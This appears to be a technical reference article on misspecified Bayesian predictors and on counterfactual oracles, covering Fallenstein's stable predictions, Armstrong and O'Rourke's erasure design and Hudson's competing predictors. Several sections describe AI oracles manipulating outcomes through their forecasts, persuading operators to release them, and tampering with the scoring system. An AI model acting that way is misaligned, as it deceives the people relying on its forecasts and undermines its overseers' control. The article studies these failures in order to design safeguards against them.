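When the hypothesis class contains the truth, low regret means that the forecasts approach the true probabilities, which leads to good decisions. Neither result is guaranteed when the class does not contain the truth. *Embedded Agency* lists problems that can occur despite the regret bound: the posterior may oscillate forever, probabilities may not match frequencies, and estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad. The predictor may also be wrong about hidden variables and causes.

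The fair coin example shows that the predictor's forecasts can be badly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 75 per cent happen about 75 per cent of the time. The predictor with two hypotheses gives heads a probability of about 75 per cent on long runs of flips, but heads comes up half the time. Someone who kept records could correct for this by reading every such forecast as 50 per cent, but the predictor can't unless its class includes a hypothesis that makes the correction.

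A Bayesian predictor's probabilities can swing forever even when it has infinitely many hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a post that argues for going beyond standard Bayesian predictors, considers a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The predictor uses Laplace's rule, so its hypotheses are coins of every possible bias. None of them can predict every flip perfectly, though a short program could. By the end of a long run, about two thirds of all flips so far match that run, so the predictor gives that outcome a probability of about 2/3. Every flip in the next run has the opposite outcome, and the predictor favours the wrong side for the first third of it. Its regret is still tiny, with a total loss after a million flips within 14 nats of that of the best fixed bias in hindsight.

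Low regret is also compatible with large errors about rare events. Suppose a bus breaks down on one day in a thousand, and a predictor has two hypotheses:

| | Ordinary delays | Chance of a breakdown | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | Correct | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006 nats |
| Hypothesis B | Slightly wrong | 1 in 1,000 (correct) | 0.010 nats |

Hypothesis A loses an extra 6.9 nats at every breakdown, but breakdowns are so rare that this hardly affects its average loss. By Berk's theorem, the posterior concentrates on A. After decades of observation and many breakdowns, the predictor still understates the probability of a breakdown by a factor of a thousand, even though its regret is almost zero. A guardrail with this flaw would badly misjudge the few actions that matter most, despite being accurate on nearly every action it assessed.

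The choice between the hypotheses is also fragile. If A put the chance of a breakdown at one in a billion, its average log loss would rise to 0.013 nats and the predictor would favor B. Log loss grows without limit as the probability given to an event that occurs approaches zero, so a model's treatment of extreme cases can decide the comparison. Jewson warns that slightly changing how a model treats extreme values, or removing one outlier, can lead to very different conclusions.

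So the errors of a misspecified predictor needn't cancel out. Hypothesis A is wrong in the same direction every day, although nothing in it aims to mislead anyone. (Hypotheses that mislead on purpose are a separate problem.)

### Wrong models that produce their own evidence

A predictor that guides actions can affect which data it sees. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) study what happens when people act on wrong models, watch the results and update by Bayes' rule.

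In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, and feedback has no effect. A student who did badly the first time will probably do better the second time because bad performances are unusual. The instructor instead assumes that the second performance equals the first plus some effect of her feedback, and she tries to learn the effects of praise and criticism. She wants good second performances but dislikes giving dishonest feedback, such as criticising an above-average performance.

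Let performances have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the penalty for dishonest feedback be twice the performance's distance from the average. The instructor starts honestly, praising everyone above 0 and criticising everyone below. She then fits her model to a large batch of results, works out the best cutoff and repeats the process with new students.

| Cutoff for praise | Share of students criticised | Apparent effect of criticism | Apparent effect of praise | New best cutoff |
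|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.80 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 79% | +0.37 | −1.37 | 0.87 |
| 0.87 | 81% | +0.34 | −1.42 | 0.88 |
| 0.88 | 81% | +0.33 | −1.43 | 0.88 |

She ends up criticising four students in five. As she criticises more of them, only exceptional performances earn praise, and these are followed by the largest drops, so praise looks even more harmful than before. Seeing more students won't correct her, because her beliefs already fit the results of her own behaviour as well as her model allows. If her model also let her estimate how much the second performance depends on the first, she would learn that the two are independent and that feedback has no effect.

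Esponda and Pouzo call such a resting point a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It requires two things of each player:

- Her strategy is the best one given her beliefs.
- Her beliefs give weight only to the hypotheses in her class that are closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, where the strategies people actually use determine the data.

A Nash equilibrium requires the players' beliefs to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their finite setting has a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles on one. The Berk-Nash definition requires only that beliefs about actions nobody takes come from the player's class.

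Their example of a monopolist shows how poor those beliefs can be. She can charge 2 or 10. On average she would sell 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher one, earning 68 or 20. She assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the lines she considers possible aren't steep enough to fit both prices. If she always charges 2, the closest line predicts her sales at that price perfectly, and her regret is zero. The same line predicts sales of 10 units at the higher price, five times the real figure, and revenue of 100, so she raises the price. If she then kept it at 10, the lower price would look more profitable under the lines that fit best, and she would lower it again.

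No single price is stable. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, the seller charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, and her best-fitting line makes the two prices look equally good. Learners don't always reach such an equilibrium. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, point out that misspecified learners' actions sometimes never converge.

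Thompson sampling, which helps agents with a grain of truth to escape dogmatic beliefs, can keep a misspecified agent's beliefs and choices changing forever. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study an agent that uses Thompson sampling to choose repeatedly between options and considers only two models of those options. They classify every possible long-run outcome. In some cases the agent becomes certain of one model. In others its beliefs and choices keep fluctuating however much data it collects. Its beliefs then have a stable long-run distribution, but no Berk-Nash equilibrium describes the behaviour.

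These results apply only to a learner whose choices affect its later data, so they don't cover a system trained once on a fixed record, as Bengio and his co-authors propose. But if developers train its successor on a record that includes the results of following its advice, the two systems together could repeat the instructor's mistake.

### The hypothesis class of a neural network

It isn't obvious what misspecification means for a neural network, because nobody writes down a list of hypotheses for one. One could take the class to be all the predictors that the network's architecture can represent, with one predictor for each setting of its parameters. That class is enormous, but Jewson cautions that even very complex models can be misspecified, so it may not contain the truth. Training also picks a single setting instead of keeping a posterior over all of them.

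It is often more useful to treat the environments that produced the training data as the hypothesis class, since an ideally trained network would forecast like the Bayes mixture over them. The network then updates as it reads a new sequence, with its parameters fixed. On this view, the network is misspecified whenever the sequence comes from an environment that wasn't in the training data.

Suppose developers train a network on sequences of coin flips, and the coin in each sequence has a heads probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. The ideal network would behave like the predictor with two hypotheses. On a fair coin, it would become almost certain of one bias, then of the other, and keep switching forever. A network could also learn something simpler, such as using the share of heads so far as its forecast. This network would do slightly worse in training but much better on a fair coin.

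Training barely favours one behaviour over the other on a fair coin. After 100 flips, a fair coin has shown between 40 and 60 heads about 96 per cent of the time, but a coin from the training data has done so only about 7 times in 10,000. If a network matches the ideal everywhere else but forecasts one half for the next flip whenever the count is in that range, its expected training loss on that flip rises by only about 0.00009 nats. For sequences of 1,000 flips, the increase is far too small to detect with any realistic amount of training.

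Li and Teng's result on nearly Bayesian networks likewise shows that a low average loss allows many bad forecasts in rare environments. The loss is even weaker evidence about environments that never occur in training, where a network's behavior depends on its architecture and training details. It may oscillate as an exact Bayesian would, avoid oscillating by using a cruder rule, or do something else. To find out, developers have to test it on sequences from outside the training family, and a good result on fair coins wouldn't show how it handles an environment that reacts to its forecasts.

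## How a counterfactual oracle works

A predictor with a perfect model of how people react to its forecasts can still be dangerous, because it can choose the forecast that makes people easiest to predict. Benya Fallenstein, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, illustrated this with a tennis player about to play ten matches. The predictor lists a win or a loss for each match and gets a point for every correct entry. The player normally wins each match with probability 3/4. But he sees the list after the second match, and if it shows ten losses, he loses heart and loses the last eight.

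A list of ten wins scores 7.5 points on average. A list of ten losses scores 8.5, because the player has a 1/4 chance of losing each of the first two matches and then, discouraged by the list, is certain to lose the other eight. Compared with listing ten wins, this loses one point on average on the first two matches but gains two on the rest. A predictor that maximises its expected score therefore announces ten losses, even though this makes the player lose matches they would probably have won.

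### Two roles for one prediction

The list affects the score in two ways. The player reads it, which can change the results, and the scorer compares it with those results. S(a, q) is the expected number of points when the player reads list a and the scorer compares list q with what happens. The predictor in the example chooses its list p to maximise S(p, p), so it can raise its score either by matching the results or by changing them.

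Fallenstein's remedy keeps only the first kind of gain. The predictor looks for a list p* that is the best match for the results, given that the player reads p*:

S(p*, p*) ≥ S(p*, q) for every list q.

| Player reads | Scorer compares | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten losses | Ten losses | 8.5 |
| Ten losses | Two wins, then eight losses | 9.5 |
| Ten wins | Ten wins | 7.5 |
| Ten wins | Two wins, then eight losses | 3.5 |

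The list of ten losses fails the test because another list would fit the discouraged player's results better. If he reads any other list, he is more likely to win than lose each match, so ten wins fits his results best and is the only list that passes.

Fallenstein imagined two machines. One, on Earth, shows the player a list. The other, on the Moon, only watches and tries to choose a list that matches the results. The machine on Earth shows the list it predicts the machine on the Moon will choose. The machine on the Moon chooses as if it could not affect the results, so discouraging the player would not help it match them.

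In some cases, no prediction remains accurate once people act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. Any forecast above 70 per cent therefore lowers the true risk to 20 per cent, and any other forecast leaves it at 90 per cent.

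Fallenstein's answer is to have the predictor choose at random, drawing the announced prediction and the scored prediction separately from the same distribution. If the hospital's predictor must use whole percentages, it can predict 71 per cent for about 28 per cent of these patients and 70 per cent for the rest. Their average risk is then about 70.5 per cent, and the two predictions score equally well against it. The argument that proves Nash equilibria exist also proves that a stable random choice exists whenever the number of possible predictions is finite. The random choice in the hospital example is stable, but it leaves 72 per cent of the patients without care that would greatly improve their chances.

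### Stable predictions that still decide the outcome

Forecasts are more often probabilities than lists of wins and losses. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast for any fixed announcement is the true probability that results from that announcement. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the predictions meeting Fallenstein's condition are then exactly the self-confirming ones. At least one exists if the true probability changes continuously with the forecast, a condition that sharp thresholds like the hospital's don't meet.

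In the bank example, the false forecast of 7 per cent fails this test, but 10, 60 and 90 per cent all pass. The test doesn't determine which of those three the newspaper prints.

The choice may then depend on chance details of training. One simple procedure replaces each forecast with the probability that announcing it would produce. If it starts at 50 per cent, the next forecast is 47.6, and later ones fall towards 10. If it starts at 70, the next is 71.8, and later ones rise towards 90. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system could be safer than one that maximises its score, because it doesn't choose between self-confirming forecasts to serve any goal, though the depositors' savings still depend on the starting forecast.

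Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities. In the simplest version, this set is an interval from the probability with no forecast to the self-confirming value that the procedure above would reach from there. Suppose a run has a 40 per cent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and the procedure would reach 10 per cent. The system would then report "10 to 40 per cent", provided that announcing a range never moves the outcome further than announcing some single value within it would. But to apply this rule, the system has to estimate how people would react to many reports that nobody ever publishes, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this.

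Fallenstein proposed the original condition as an idea worth exploring, but was unsure whether it always prevents manipulation. In some realistic cases, the only stable predictions might be manipulative.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler remedy for the tennis problem, which is to hide the prediction from the player on rare, randomly chosen occasions and score it only then. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a version of *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, develops this idea into a full design.

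The oracle gives its answer, and a random device then decides what happens to it. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. With some small probability ε the device erases the answer instead. Nobody ever reads it, but an automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The payoff is

R′ = I_E · R,

where R is the ordinary score for accuracy and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. The expected payoff is therefore ε times the expected score in the erased episodes. Since nobody reads the answer in those episodes, it can't affect the outcome. If R is a proper score for some quantity F, such as minus the squared error, the best answer is

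E(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

In the tennis example, the player always performs normally when the list is erased. If the chance of erasure is one in a hundred, the payoffs are as follows.

| List | Expected points if the player reads it | Expected points if nobody reads it | Expected payoff with erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten losses | 8.5 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
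| Two wins, then eight losses | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.035 |
| Ten wins | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.075 |

A list of ten wins is best for any erasure probability above zero. The design also deals with answers that would persuade somebody to release the system. By the time anyone reads such an answer, the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. If nobody reads it because it was erased, the answer scores badly because it isn't an accurate forecast.

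*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. In this diagram, the copy with readers has no effect on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence actual events.

In the bank example, a counterfactual oracle gives a single answer, the 40 per cent chance of a run when nobody publishes a forecast. But publishing that figure lowers the chance to 35.5 per cent, so the forecast is slightly too high once people have read it.

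Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of gap by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If investors saw them, each company earned 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of its forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 with no published forecast, the trained network forecasts 6, and publication raises the profit to 7.8. The self-confirming forecast would be 10.5.

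Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who has read it knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. How serious this is depends on what the reader wants to know. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives the example of a traffic forecast that leads drivers to change their routes and so prevents the jam it predicted. Those drivers need to know what would happen without a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) likewise points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can use to prevent the predicted outcome. But an investor who asks what a company will earn after the forecast is published needs a forecast that accounts for the effects of its own publication.

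The erased forecast of 90 per cent would be useful to the hospital, because it prompts the extra care that brings the risk down to 20. However, each erasure leaves a patient of this type without that care. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. No patient then has to go without a forecast, but the answer depends on a model of a situation that never occurs, so nobody can check it against results.

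The design also restricts what people can ask. The automatic system has to judge the answer without human help, and the event has to take place even when the answer is erased. An oracle can't learn whether a medical treatment works unless doctors sometimes try the treatment without reading its answer. After an erasure, the operators must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could predict that they would, and it would then forecast a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer.

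Within these limits, the operators can get long answers by asking many questions in one episode and adding up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability. Under one suitable scoring rule, an honest report of an outcome with probability q scores q² on average, or 0.36 for a probability of 60 per cent and 0.09 for 30 per cent. The oracle therefore does best by naming the most likely outcome and giving its true probability.

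### The design as a way of training

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent that maximises a reward, but developers today train neural networks by adjusting their parameters. Wei Dai restates the design in terms of neural network training in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*.

The developers use supervised learning, in which a program compares the network's answer with a label and adjusts the parameters to bring the answer closer to the label. In the tennis example, the label is the list of actual results. The answer must not influence the label, so it stays in protected storage until the matches are over. People may see the question in the meantime. Training continues for as long as the network is in use, which lets it adapt when the world changes. The developers choose the training episodes at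 random, after the network has answered. An erasure means that they have chosen the current episode for training.

Paul Christiano had proposed much the same procedure under the name counterfactual oversight. In his version, the network predicts what a human overseer would say if consulted, and its predictions help to supervise a larger AI system. Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions a day and the overseer has time to review 100. The network predicts her verdict on every action. She reviews 100 chosen at random, without seeing the predictions, and her verdicts become the training labels. For the other 9,900 actions, the network's predictions stand in for her verdicts.

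Choosing training episodes at random has an advantage over training on historical data. Rubi and Johannes note that historical data contain no examples in which the network's own answer affected the outcome, so training on them doesn't settle whether the network will later predict the world with its answer in it or the world without it. Under random erasure, any episode might become a training episode, and the network's input doesn't show which ones will. Christiano argues that the training cases therefore can't differ noticeably from the cases in which people use the network's answers, so a network that behaves well in training must also behave well when its answers are used.

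This guarantee concerns averages, and rare failures can take a long time to show up in training. If a network gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand episodes and the developers erase one answer in a hundred, training includes a dangerous answer only about once in 100,000 episodes. By then people have read about 99 other dangerous answers. Erasing answers more often would shorten the delay, but people would lose more of the answers they asked for. Rubi and Johannes also warn that the procedure can be slow and expensive, because every label has to wait for the outcome.

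### Tampering with the score

The argument from the payoff formula assumes that the scoring machinery is secure. Wei Dai first thought a simple comparison between two stored values would be safe enough. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the score comes from a physical system that the oracle's behaviour could affect. Making that system hard to hack would be like making a box hard to escape from, and the developers would still be running "a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

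Another commenter replied that gradient descent doesn't reward tampering. It computes how a small change in the answer would change its distance from the label, treating the label as fixed. It therefore improves the match in the second of Fallenstein's two places and ignores any effect the answer has through the first. On this view, the objection concerns inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on.

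The reply doesn't dispose of the worry, and Wei Dai's own view changed in the discussion. Consider three systems that a training run might produce:

- One minimises the distance between its answer and the label, and treats the label as beyond its influence.
- One minimises the same distance, but would change the label if it could.
- One minimises the number that the scoring computer records.

All three behave identically as long as no opportunity for tampering arises, so they get the same scores. Only the first is safe, and Wei Dai considers it a rather unnatural kind of agent to expect from training. If one of the others tampered successfully, its recorded loss would fall to zero and training would stop correcting it.

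A system that takes later episodes into account is dangerous even if its scores are secure. Suppose that a tennis player who reads a list of ten losses will lose every match in all later seasons. Announcing ten losses lowers this season's expected payoff from 0.075 to 0.025. But the player reads the list 99 per cent of the time, and each later season then yields 0.1 instead of 0.075 because its results are certain. A system that counts only the present season still announces ten wins, but one that also counts at least three later seasons does better by announcing ten losses. Shutting the oracle down after each answer keeps the episodes separate in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network will treat them as separate.

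The training method affects how likely such a system is. Suppose developers scrambled all of a network's parameters after every failed episode and left them alone after every success. This would select for parameters that lead to success in later episodes, by whatever means. Ordinary gradient descent has no obvious mechanism for this, because it adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss in the current episode. The commenters on Wei Dai's post largely agreed, though one thought training might still produce a system that optimizes beyond the current episode if such systems are simpler or easier to find.

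Hudson adds that selection can also happen outside gradient descent, for example when companies compete and keep the systems whose forecasts score best. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 proposal would also prevent this, because it bars developers from letting the effects of a system's published answers influence the choice of its successors. Like the reply to Turner, the proposal still depends on training being unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

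### Predictors that compete

Hudson's own remedy lets people read every answer, including those that count towards the score. People first ask the predictor for a separate forecast for each action they might take in response. In the hospital example, the honest forecasts are a 90 per cent risk of death without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. Since each forecast already specifies the response, how the hospital would react to the forecast no longer matters.

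The predictor can still influence which action the hospital chooses. If it forecasts honestly, the hospital provides the care and the predictor's expected log loss is 0.50 nats. If it instead says 95 per cent with care, the hospital withholds the care, the forecast of 90 per cent without care is correct, and the expected loss is 0.33 nats. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single predictor if the decision-maker always picks the action that looks best.

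Hudson solves it with two or more predictors. Each gets its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so with two predictors, Ann and Ben,

Ann's payoff = Ann's accuracy score − Ben's accuracy score.

For each action, the hospital believes the more favourable of the two forecasts, then picks the action that looks best. Suppose both predictors falsely claim a 95 per cent risk with care. The hospital withholds care, both are equally accurate about what follows, and both payoffs are zero. If Ben instead honestly says 20 per cent, the hospital provides care. His expected loss is then 0.50 nats against Ann's 2.41, so his expected payoff is 1.91 and hers is −1.91. When both are honest, neither can gain by steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, because the other's score would rise equally.

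Hudson proves that with this rule the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. He also proves that any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike and achieves this must have the same zero-sum form. He concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The list of actions can be long, because the decision-maker can compare groups of actions and halve the list each time, which finds the best of a thousand in about ten steps. But an action described too loosely leaves some room for manipulation. For example, a predictor asked about restaurants could still influence what a diner orders.

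The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Under the theorem, they have a positive reason to be honest only about the action taken, although a rival could exploit a large enough lie about another action.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let ordinary training reward a network for influencing the decision. The network became more accurate about the chosen action, but its accuracy across all the actions rose early and then fell, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept rising. A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

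Joint scoring works without erasing answers and gives people a forecast of what would follow from each response they are considering. However, it requires a list of those responses, and the predictors must share much the same information. If none of the predictors includes the true hypothesis, they may agree on a wrong forecast, and the hospital will then be unable to detect the error from their scores.

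## What erasing the answer removes and what it leaves

A counterfactual oracle learns only from episodes in which nobody read its answer. The outcome of such an episode doesn't depend on that answer, but it can still depend on other answers, including some that the same oracle gives at other times. The oracle's hypotheses may therefore still need to describe the oracle itself, so the grain-of-truth problem can remain.

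One company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment earns a profit of 6 if investors see no forecast, and 4.2 + 0.6 × the forecast if they see one. Suppose a fund asks a counterfactual oracle in January what profit the company will report in December. The fund publishes the answer unless a random device erases it, which happens 1% of the time.

| What the profit may depend on | Effect of erasing the January answer | Must a true hypothesis describe an oracle? |
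|---|---|---|
| The January answer | Removes the dependence | No |
| Answers from earlier years | None, but these answers are already on record | No |
| The same oracle's answers between January and December | None | Yes, the oracle itself |
| Other oracles' answers | None, unless the device erases them too | Yes, the other oracles |

### The present answer and past answers

Erasure completely removes the dependence on the January answer. Even Putnam's opponent, which does the opposite of each forecast, has no forecast to read in an erased episode. It could still run its own copy of the oracle's program, work out the missing answer and contradict it, so the operators have to guard the program as well as the answer.

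The oracle still has to account for the effects of its past answers. Last year's forecast, for example, may have persuaded investors to put money into the company. But that forecast is now a number in the record, so a hypothesis has to describe how investors respond to a forecast of 6 and needn't explain why the oracle gave it. This affects which hypotheses can be in the class, because no program can compute the forecasts of Solomonoff's M, but a program can easily take M's past forecasts as input. The operators only have to make sure that the oracle's data include everything it has published.

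### Answers that come later

Suppose the fund asks again in July, and investors act on the latest forecast they have read. If the device erases the January answer, investors will still read the July answer 99 times in 100, so in January the oracle has to predict its own July answer, which it can do in this example. The July answer counts only if the device erases it too, in which case investors have seen no forecast, so the oracle will answer 6. Investors who read 6 raise the profit to 7.8. The best January answer is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.8, although the profit with no forecasts would be 6.

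The reasoning stops there because July is the last time the fund asks. If the fund asked every day, the January forecast would depend on hundreds of later ones, and each of those would depend on what the oracle had learned by then. A true hypothesis would have to reproduce the oracle's learning, which no program can do if the oracle is a Bayes mixture over all programs. The true hypothesis would then be missing from the class again.

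Rubi and Johannes expect this to happen in practice, because operators who receive a blank will want the answer and will ask again, perhaps in different words. If a network can't distinguish the second request from the first, it gives the same answer to both. Nearly all its labels then come from episodes in which investors read that answer on the second attempt, and training pulls the forecast close to the self-confirming value of 10.5. Even if nobody asks again, a published answer about the company's sales reveals much of an erased answer about its profit.

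Repeating a question does harm only when reading the second answer changes the result. In the tennis example, a second oracle would list ten wins, the player would read the list and play normally, and the first oracle's best list would still be ten wins.

The operators could avoid the problem by asking no related questions after an erasure until the outcome is known. Suppose a fund asks one question a day about prices 30 days ahead. With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, it would on average ask for 100 days and then stop for 30, leaving it without an oracle 23 per cent of the time. It could perhaps insure against the losses.

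### Oracles that learn from one another

It doesn't help for one fund to stay silent if a rival has its own oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer, but accounts for people reading the other oracle's answer.

The company example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose two funds each erase 1 per cent of their answers, independently of one another. When one fund's device erases an answer, investors nearly always read the other fund's. If both oracles give the same forecast f, the best f satisfies

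f = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6f) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives about 10.4. A lone oracle would say 6. With two oracles, erasure has almost no effect, because whenever one forecast disappears an equivalent one reaches the investors. With ten oracles the loss of any one of them would matter even less.

A lone counterfactual oracle forecasts a 40 per cent chance of a run on the bank. Two oracles with independent erasures can settle at about 10.5 per cent or about 88.5 per cent, depending on where their training started. Raising the erasure rate above about 6 per cent eliminates the higher forecast, but the pair then settles at about 13 per cent, still far from the lone oracle's 40 per cent.

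The hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70 per cent. Two oracles can contradict each other there, one forecasting a risk of about 20 per cent and the other 90, and both be almost exactly right whenever they are scored. When the device erases the low forecast, doctors read the high one and provide the extra care, which reduces the risk to 20 per cent. When it erases the high forecast, they read the low one and withhold the care, so the risk stays at 90 per cent.

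Ann and Ben are in this situation in the repeated games. Each oracle's true environment contains the other oracle, which is learning about the first. For both to have a grain of truth, there would have to be a class that contains Bayesian predictors with priors over that same class. Reflective oracles provide such a class in theory, but no computable predictor can.

### Erasing all the answers at once

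A commenter on Wei Dai's post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, attributes the problem to oracles using separate random devices and suggests that they share one. If ten funds each erase 1 per cent of their answers, the chance that investors see no forecast is 1 in 10^20 with independent devices and 1 in 100 with a shared one. With a shared device, every oracle learns only from episodes in which investors saw no forecast, and the best forecast of the company's profit is 6 again.

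The funds would have to agree on which questions are related and how long to stay silent after an erasure. Each would have a reason to cheat, because a fund that secretly kept its forecast during a joint erasure would have the only forecast in the market. Deciding which systems the agreement should cover is also hard. Rubi and Johannes point out that ordinary software already makes predictions that move markets, and that people can create an asset bubble without technical help. A simple forecasting program doesn't bring back the grain-of-truth problem by itself, since a hypothesis can describe it like any other part of the market, but an analyst who tries to guess what the oracles would have said does.

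Rubi and Johannes also consider oracles that forecast a different imaginary world. In a world where this particular oracle doesn't exist, people would probably build another and ask it the same question. Its answer would depend on a further imagined oracle, and so on. A world in which nobody can build oracles avoids this regress, but nobody knows how to train for it, because no random device can make that world occur, even for a day. The same problem applies to a commenter's suggestion of a world where oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers. Joint erasure is a limited version of that suggestion, with the advantage that it produces labels.

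### What people do with a blank

Erasure is supposed to show the oracle what happens when everything is normal except that its answer is missing. But people who expect an answer and receive a blank may not behave normally. They may put off a decision, look for advice elsewhere, or suspect that somebody is hiding bad news. (The device erases answers at random, so a blank is no evidence of anything, but investors have to know this and believe it.)

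Suppose a blank in place of the forecast makes some investors nervous, which reduces the company's profit from 6 to 5. The oracle learns to say 5, which accurately predicts the profit when investors see a blank. But the profit would be 6 in an ordinary market without forecasts, and 7.2 if investors read the oracle's forecast of 5. These differences won't show up in the oracle's scores, because every label comes from an episode in which investors saw a blank.

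Rare erasures probably make this worse. A trader who receives a blank every other day will have a routine for it, but one who receives a blank once in a hundred days may not. Frequent erasures make blanks ordinary, but they also remove more answers.

### A sequence of oracles

Another early proposal replaces a single oracle with a sequence. Oracle 0 always returns a blank. Oracle 1 forecasts what happens when people receive that blank, and each later oracle forecasts what happens when people read the previous oracle's answer instead of its own.

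| | Company's profit | Chance of a bank run | Patient's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle 1 | 6 | 40% | 90% |
| Oracle 2 | 7.8 | 35.5% | 20% |
| Oracle 3 | 8.9 | 30.4% | 90% |
| Oracle 4 | 9.5 | 25.0% | 20% |
| Where the sequence leads | 10.5 | 10% | Alternates for ever |

Each row gives the result of publishing the row above, so the gap between consecutive rows is the error of the earlier forecast once people have read it. For the company, this error shrinks at every step. For the bank, it grows from 4.5 to 5.4 percentage points, then shrinks. For the hospital, it stays at 70 points, and adding another oracle only reverses the forecast, just as extra depth did when Ann and Ben simulated each other's programs.

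An endless sequence would lead to a self-confirming forecast that nobody chose, and in the bank example, which forecast it reached would depend on the starting point. The proposal therefore stops the sequence early and picks a level from 0 to 3 at random each time, with level 3 the most likely. People usually read oracle 3's answer. When they read oracle 2's answer instead, the outcome is used to train oracle 3. Similarly, outcomes after people read oracle 1's answer train oracle 2, and outcomes after they see a blank train oracle 1.

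This softens the effect of odd behaviour. If nervous investors reduce the profit by 1 whenever they receive a blank, oracle 1's forecast is 1 too low, but oracle 2's is only 0.6 too low and oracle 3's 0.36. (Where people react more than one for one to a forecast, the error would grow instead.)

Operators can also spare the oracles from modelling each other by including earlier answers in the question. Oracle 3 then doesn't have to work out what oracle 2 would say, because oracle 2's answer is already on record, like last year's forecast. In a related proposal by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor treats its own published answer as imposed from outside, and separate, auditable code chooses what to publish. Heitzig's system has to predict how people would react to many possible reports, but only the report actually made gets a label, which Heitzig notes as an open problem. Choosing the level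 at random would at least provide labels for several reports. None of this deals with later answers or those from a rival's oracle, which the operators would still have to erase or include in the question.

### The price of rare labels

Suppose the operators have dealt with all these dependencies, so that the oracle's prior really does give some weight to the truth. It still learns slowly, because most of its answers never produce a label. The cost has a simple upper bound, which is this reference's own derivation from the ln(1/w) ceiling on a Bayes mixture's total divergence. It needs three assumptions:

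- The oracle is an exact Bayes mixture that updates on the outcome of every erased question and on no other outcomes.
- Its prior gives weight w to a hypothesis with the correct probabilities for what happens when nobody reads the answer.
- After each answer, the device erases it with probability e, independently of the question, the answer, everything that came before and what would happen if nobody read it.

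Let d_t be the divergence of the forecast on question t from those correct probabilities, and let X_t be 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if not. The usual ceiling applies to the questions that produce labels:

Σ E[X_t d_t] ≤ ln(1/w).

The oracle has already committed itself to an answer when the device acts, so the size of its error can't depend on the erasure. Therefore E[X_t d_t] = e E[d_t], and dividing by e gives

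Σ E[d_t] ≤ ln(1/w)/e, summing over all questions, erased or not.

With w = 2^(−100) and e = 1 per cent, the ceiling rises from 69.3 nats to about 6,930.

| Questions asked | Labels, on average | Ceiling on average error per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.69 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.007 nats |

Always answering "50 per cent" to yes-or-no questions requires no knowledge and gives an error of at most 0.69 nats per question. The bound is no better than this until the oracle has answered about 10,000 questions.

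No proof could lower the ceiling in general, as an example shows. Suppose each of 100 companies either always makes a profit or always makes a loss, and the prior treats every combination as equally likely, so the true combination has a weight of 2^(−100). The oracle loses 0.693 nats each time someone asks about a company it has no label for. If people keep asking about every company, the first label for each arrives on average at the hundredth question about it, so the expected total loss is 100 × 100 × 0.693, or about 6,930 nats.

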